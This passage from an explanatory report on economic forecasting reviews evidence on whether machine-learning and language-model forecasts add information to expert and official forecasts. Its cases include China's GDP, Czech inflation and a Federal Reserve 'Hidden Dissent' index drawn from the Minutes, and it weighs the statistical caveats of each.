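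This pattern is consistent with a λ that is low in normal times and high in a crisis. However, language models available in 2025 were trained on text about the pandemic, so their more accurate forecasts for 2020 are weak evidence that a language model would help in the next crisis.

The Czech National Bank tried something similar for inflation. Its staff asked two language models to forecast inflation over the following year, according to the bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB*. The models came from OpenAI and Grok, and the test covered the first quarter of 2019 to the last quarter of 2024, according to Central Banking's *CNB study highlights AI’s limits as inflation forecasting tool*. The bank concluded that AI could not yet replace traditional forecasting methods. Any memory of past inflation would have made the models look better than they were, so this negative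 result is easier to trust than the positive one for France.

### An encompassing regression for China

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting*, tested directly whether a benchmark encompasses machine-learning forecasts of China's GDP growth in the current quarter. The benchmark was the Yicai Research Institute's private survey of forecasts by 18 chief economists, so the result concerns expert judgement and not an official projection. The machine-learning forecasts were averages and medians of several groups of models, including random forests, boosted trees, and combinations of such methods with a factor model.

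Yang and colleagues use form (a), with the experts' error as e1. Their coefficient, 1 − λ, is the weight on the machine-learning forecast, which this report calls λ. They ran 12 regressions on 30 quarters between 2014 and 2023, pairing each of the experts' mean and median forecasts with each of six model forecasts. The estimates of λ, in this report's notation, lie between −0.08 and 0.16, and only the largest differs significantly from zero. They conclude that the experts' forecast already contains the models' information.

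The paper labels the figures of 0.03 to 0.08 beneath its estimates as t-statistics, but they must be standard errors. The estimate of 0.16 is marked as significant even though the figure beneath it is 0.06, which would be far too small for a significant t-statistic. The published error sizes also imply a standard error of 0.06 for that regression.

The table compares the experts' mean forecast with the median of all the machine-learning and combined models. The regressions fail to reject the null, and most also rule out a weight above about 0.2 because the standard errors are unusually small for 30 forecasts. A regression estimates its slope more precisely when the predictor varies more. Here the predictor is the gap between the forecasts, which became huge when the models missed the pandemic.

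| Period | Quarters in the survey | Experts' root mean squared error | Models' root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | 18 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 2020–2022 | 9 | 0.51 | 1.55 |
| 2023 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Whole record | 30 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

The models were more accurate in 21 of the 30 quarters in the two calmer periods combined, so their weight was above one half in both periods. The full-sample estimate is close to zero because the nine pandemic quarters dominate the regression, accounting for at least about three-quarters of the sum of squared gaps between the forecasts.

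The models failed in 2020 because growth fell further than it had in their training data, from 5.8% at the end of 2019 to −6.9% in the first quarter of 2020. A random forest predicts an average of past outcomes, so it cannot forecast a fall deeper than any it was trained on. Kernel ridge regression, which can extrapolate, had an error of 0.92 in 2020–2022, much lower than the tree-based models' errors but still higher than the experts'. Yang and colleagues point out that the experts could also use information about lockdowns that the models lacked.

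The expert forecasts therefore encompass the model forecasts on average over a sample that includes a pandemic, but probably not in ordinary quarters. A bank could use the models in calm periods and the experts in a crisis if it recognises the crisis in time, which would have been easy in early 2020 but may not be next time.

The one significant estimate is not strong evidence for the models. Giving the median model forecast a weight of 0.16 would have lowered the error of the experts' mean forecast by about 10%, but the same model forecast gets a weight of −0.01 against the experts' median. A Bonferroni correction for 12 tests also raises the p-value from about 0.012 to about 0.15. Yang and colleagues dropped some predictors because they did not improve the forecasts, which should have favoured the models, but the experts still did better.

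### Text as a new source of information

Economists at the European Central Bank used ChatGPT to analyse the commentary that accompanies purchasing managers' indices, which are monthly surveys of companies. Reuters reported that they found this could significantly improve GDP forecasts.

The Federal Reserve's documents allow a closer test against an official forecast. Romer and Romer (2008) found that projections by policymakers on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, added little to those of the staff. Sharpe and colleagues (2023) found that the tone of the text in staff reports predicts growth and the risk of a downturn.

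Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, looked for information in the Committee's discussions instead. The Committee has up to 19 participants, of whom 12 vote, and most disagreement never shows up as a dissenting vote. The Minutes of each meeting come out three weeks later. Their main measure is the Hidden Dissent index, which Tsang and Yang built by training a deep-learning model on the language of formal dissents and applying it to the Minutes. A high score means the discussion contained disagreement that did not appear in the vote.

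They forecast average GDP growth over the next four quarters, for 70 targets from the last quarter of 2008 to the first quarter of 2026. Their model predicts 19 quantiles of growth, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The measure of error is the pinball loss. If u is the outcome minus the predicted quantile τ, the loss is

τ × u if u is positive, and (1 − τ) × |u| if u is negative

At the 5th percentile, the pinball loss is 0.95 when the outcome is one point below the forecast and 0.05 when it is one point above, so the best forecast is one that exceeds actual growth 5% of the time. At the median, the loss is half the absolute error.

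The benchmark is a quantile regression on current growth and 123 public economic and financial series, with a ridge penalty on the coefficients of the 123 series. A second version adds an index of financial conditions. Ortiz and Rodrigo fixed the measures, penalties, sample and tests in dated records before they produced any forecasts. They had two main tests:

- **The whole distribution, against the public data.** Adding the index lowered the loss by 4.1%.
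- **The lower part of the distribution (the 5th to 25th percentiles), against the public data and financial conditions.** Adding the index lowered the loss by 4.5%.

When the benchmark included financial conditions, the gain over the whole distribution was 5.9%, but that comparison was not one of the two main tests. Most of the improvement was in the centre of the distribution, where the gains were 5.6% and 8.3%. The forecast with the index had the smaller loss for 53 of the 70 targets.

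Other measures from the same Minutes did not match these gains. The Committee's own statement of the risks to growth added little, and the length of the Minutes, which Ortiz and Rodrigo included as a placebo, made the forecasts worse. The gain over the whole distribution was still 3.8% when they rebuilt the public data from the vintages available at each date.

### Adding the staff's forecast

None of this shows that the index adds anything to an official forecast, since the Fed's staff may know more than the public data contain. Ortiz and Rodrigo therefore put the staff's growth forecast in the benchmark too. With f1 for that forecast, X for the public series and H for the index, each quantile is

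quantile τ of y = α + β f1 + Γ′X + δ H

This resembles form (b), the regression of the outcome on both forecasts, but it uses the index in place of the new forecast and adds the public series as controls. If δ is zero at every quantile, the index adds no information to the staff's forecast and the public data.

The test compares forecast losses with and without H instead of testing δ directly. Because the two models are nested, estimation noise makes this test harder for the index to pass.

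The table shows the percentage reduction in loss from adding the index, with one-sided p-values in brackets. In the last column, the benchmark also includes financial conditions.

| Benchmark | Targets | Whole distribution | Centre | Lower part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 70 | 4.1% (0.007) | 5.6% (0.003) | 4.5% (0.006) |
| Public data and professional forecasters' median | 70 | 11.5% (0.004) | 12.6% (0.002) | 5.2% (0.15) |
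| Public data and Fed staff forecast | 50 | 12.7% (0.013) | 13.6% (0.016) | 5.4% (0.077) |

The index therefore improved the forecast of growth even with the staff's forecast in the model, except perhaps in the lower part of the distribution. The staff's forecast did not significantly improve on the public data (a gain of 6.5%, p = 0.24). Over these 50 targets, the staff's forecast was also less accurate than the professional forecasters' median.

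The gains are larger when the benchmark includes the professional forecast because the index helps to correct that forecast. Disagreement on the Committee tends to be high when forecasters are pessimistic, and growth then tends to be better than they expect. On average, the professional forecast was too high by 0.7 percentage points when the index was below its median and too low by 0.5 points when the index was above it.

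The gains in the last two rows are not strictly comparable with those in the first, because the benchmarks use different penalties and estimation periods. The staff comparison ends in the first quarter of 2021 because of the five-year publication delay. Its 50 targets cover overlapping four-quarter periods, so they provide about 12 separate years of evidence.

### How far to trust the result

The index's gain depends on Ortiz and Rodrigo's choice to leave its coefficient unpenalised while penalising those of the 123 public series. They report that in a check planned in advance, penalising the index as heavily as the other series reduced the whole-distribution gain from 4.1% to 0.03%.

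They argue that a penalty strong enough to control 123 similar series would shrink any single variable to almost nothing, whatever its content. The results support this, since the penalty left the index with only 0.07% of its original coefficient in the centre of the distribution. The placebo also shows that an unpenalised coefficient does not help a useless variable. The check is therefore only weak evidence against the index, but a forecaster who treated the index as just one more series would have gained nothing from it.

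The statistical significance is borderline. After adjusting for the number of measures tried, Ortiz and Rodrigo report p-values of 0.048 and 0.045 for the two main tests, using the normal distribution. With the t distribution that Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold recommended for their small-sample correction, both rise to about 0.055. Ortiz and Rodrigo also use Bartlett weights with a short bandwidth, which tend to understate the uncertainty when targets overlap. They estimate that the 70 targets are equivalent to about 20 independent observations.

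The index was predicted in advance to help most in crises and at turning points, but the gain was 3.7% in those periods and 5.3% outside them, a difference that is not significant. Also contrary to expectations, an independent measure of disagreement, based on words such as "several" and "most" in the Minutes, did not improve the forecasts.

Disagreement scored from the meeting transcripts did not help either, over the 41 targets they cover. This is puzzling because Tsang and Yang's index for the Minutes is a prediction of the index for the transcripts. Ortiz and Rodrigo suggest that the useful information lies in what the Committee chooses to record. Alternatively, the Minutes index may have done well partly by luck.

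Fixing the tests in advance also doesn't remove hindsight from the index itself. A forecaster in 2010 could have read the Minutes, but Tsang and Yang's model did not exist yet. If the model was trained on dissents from later meetings, its early scores contain some information from the future.

The index also did not improve forecasts of inflation, the variable on which official forecasts have been hardest to beat. Ortiz and Rodrigo repeated the exercise for core and headline inflation four quarters ahead, again fixing every choice in advance. Adding the index raised the loss in the centre of the distribution by 1% to 3% for core inflation and by less than 1% for headline inflation.
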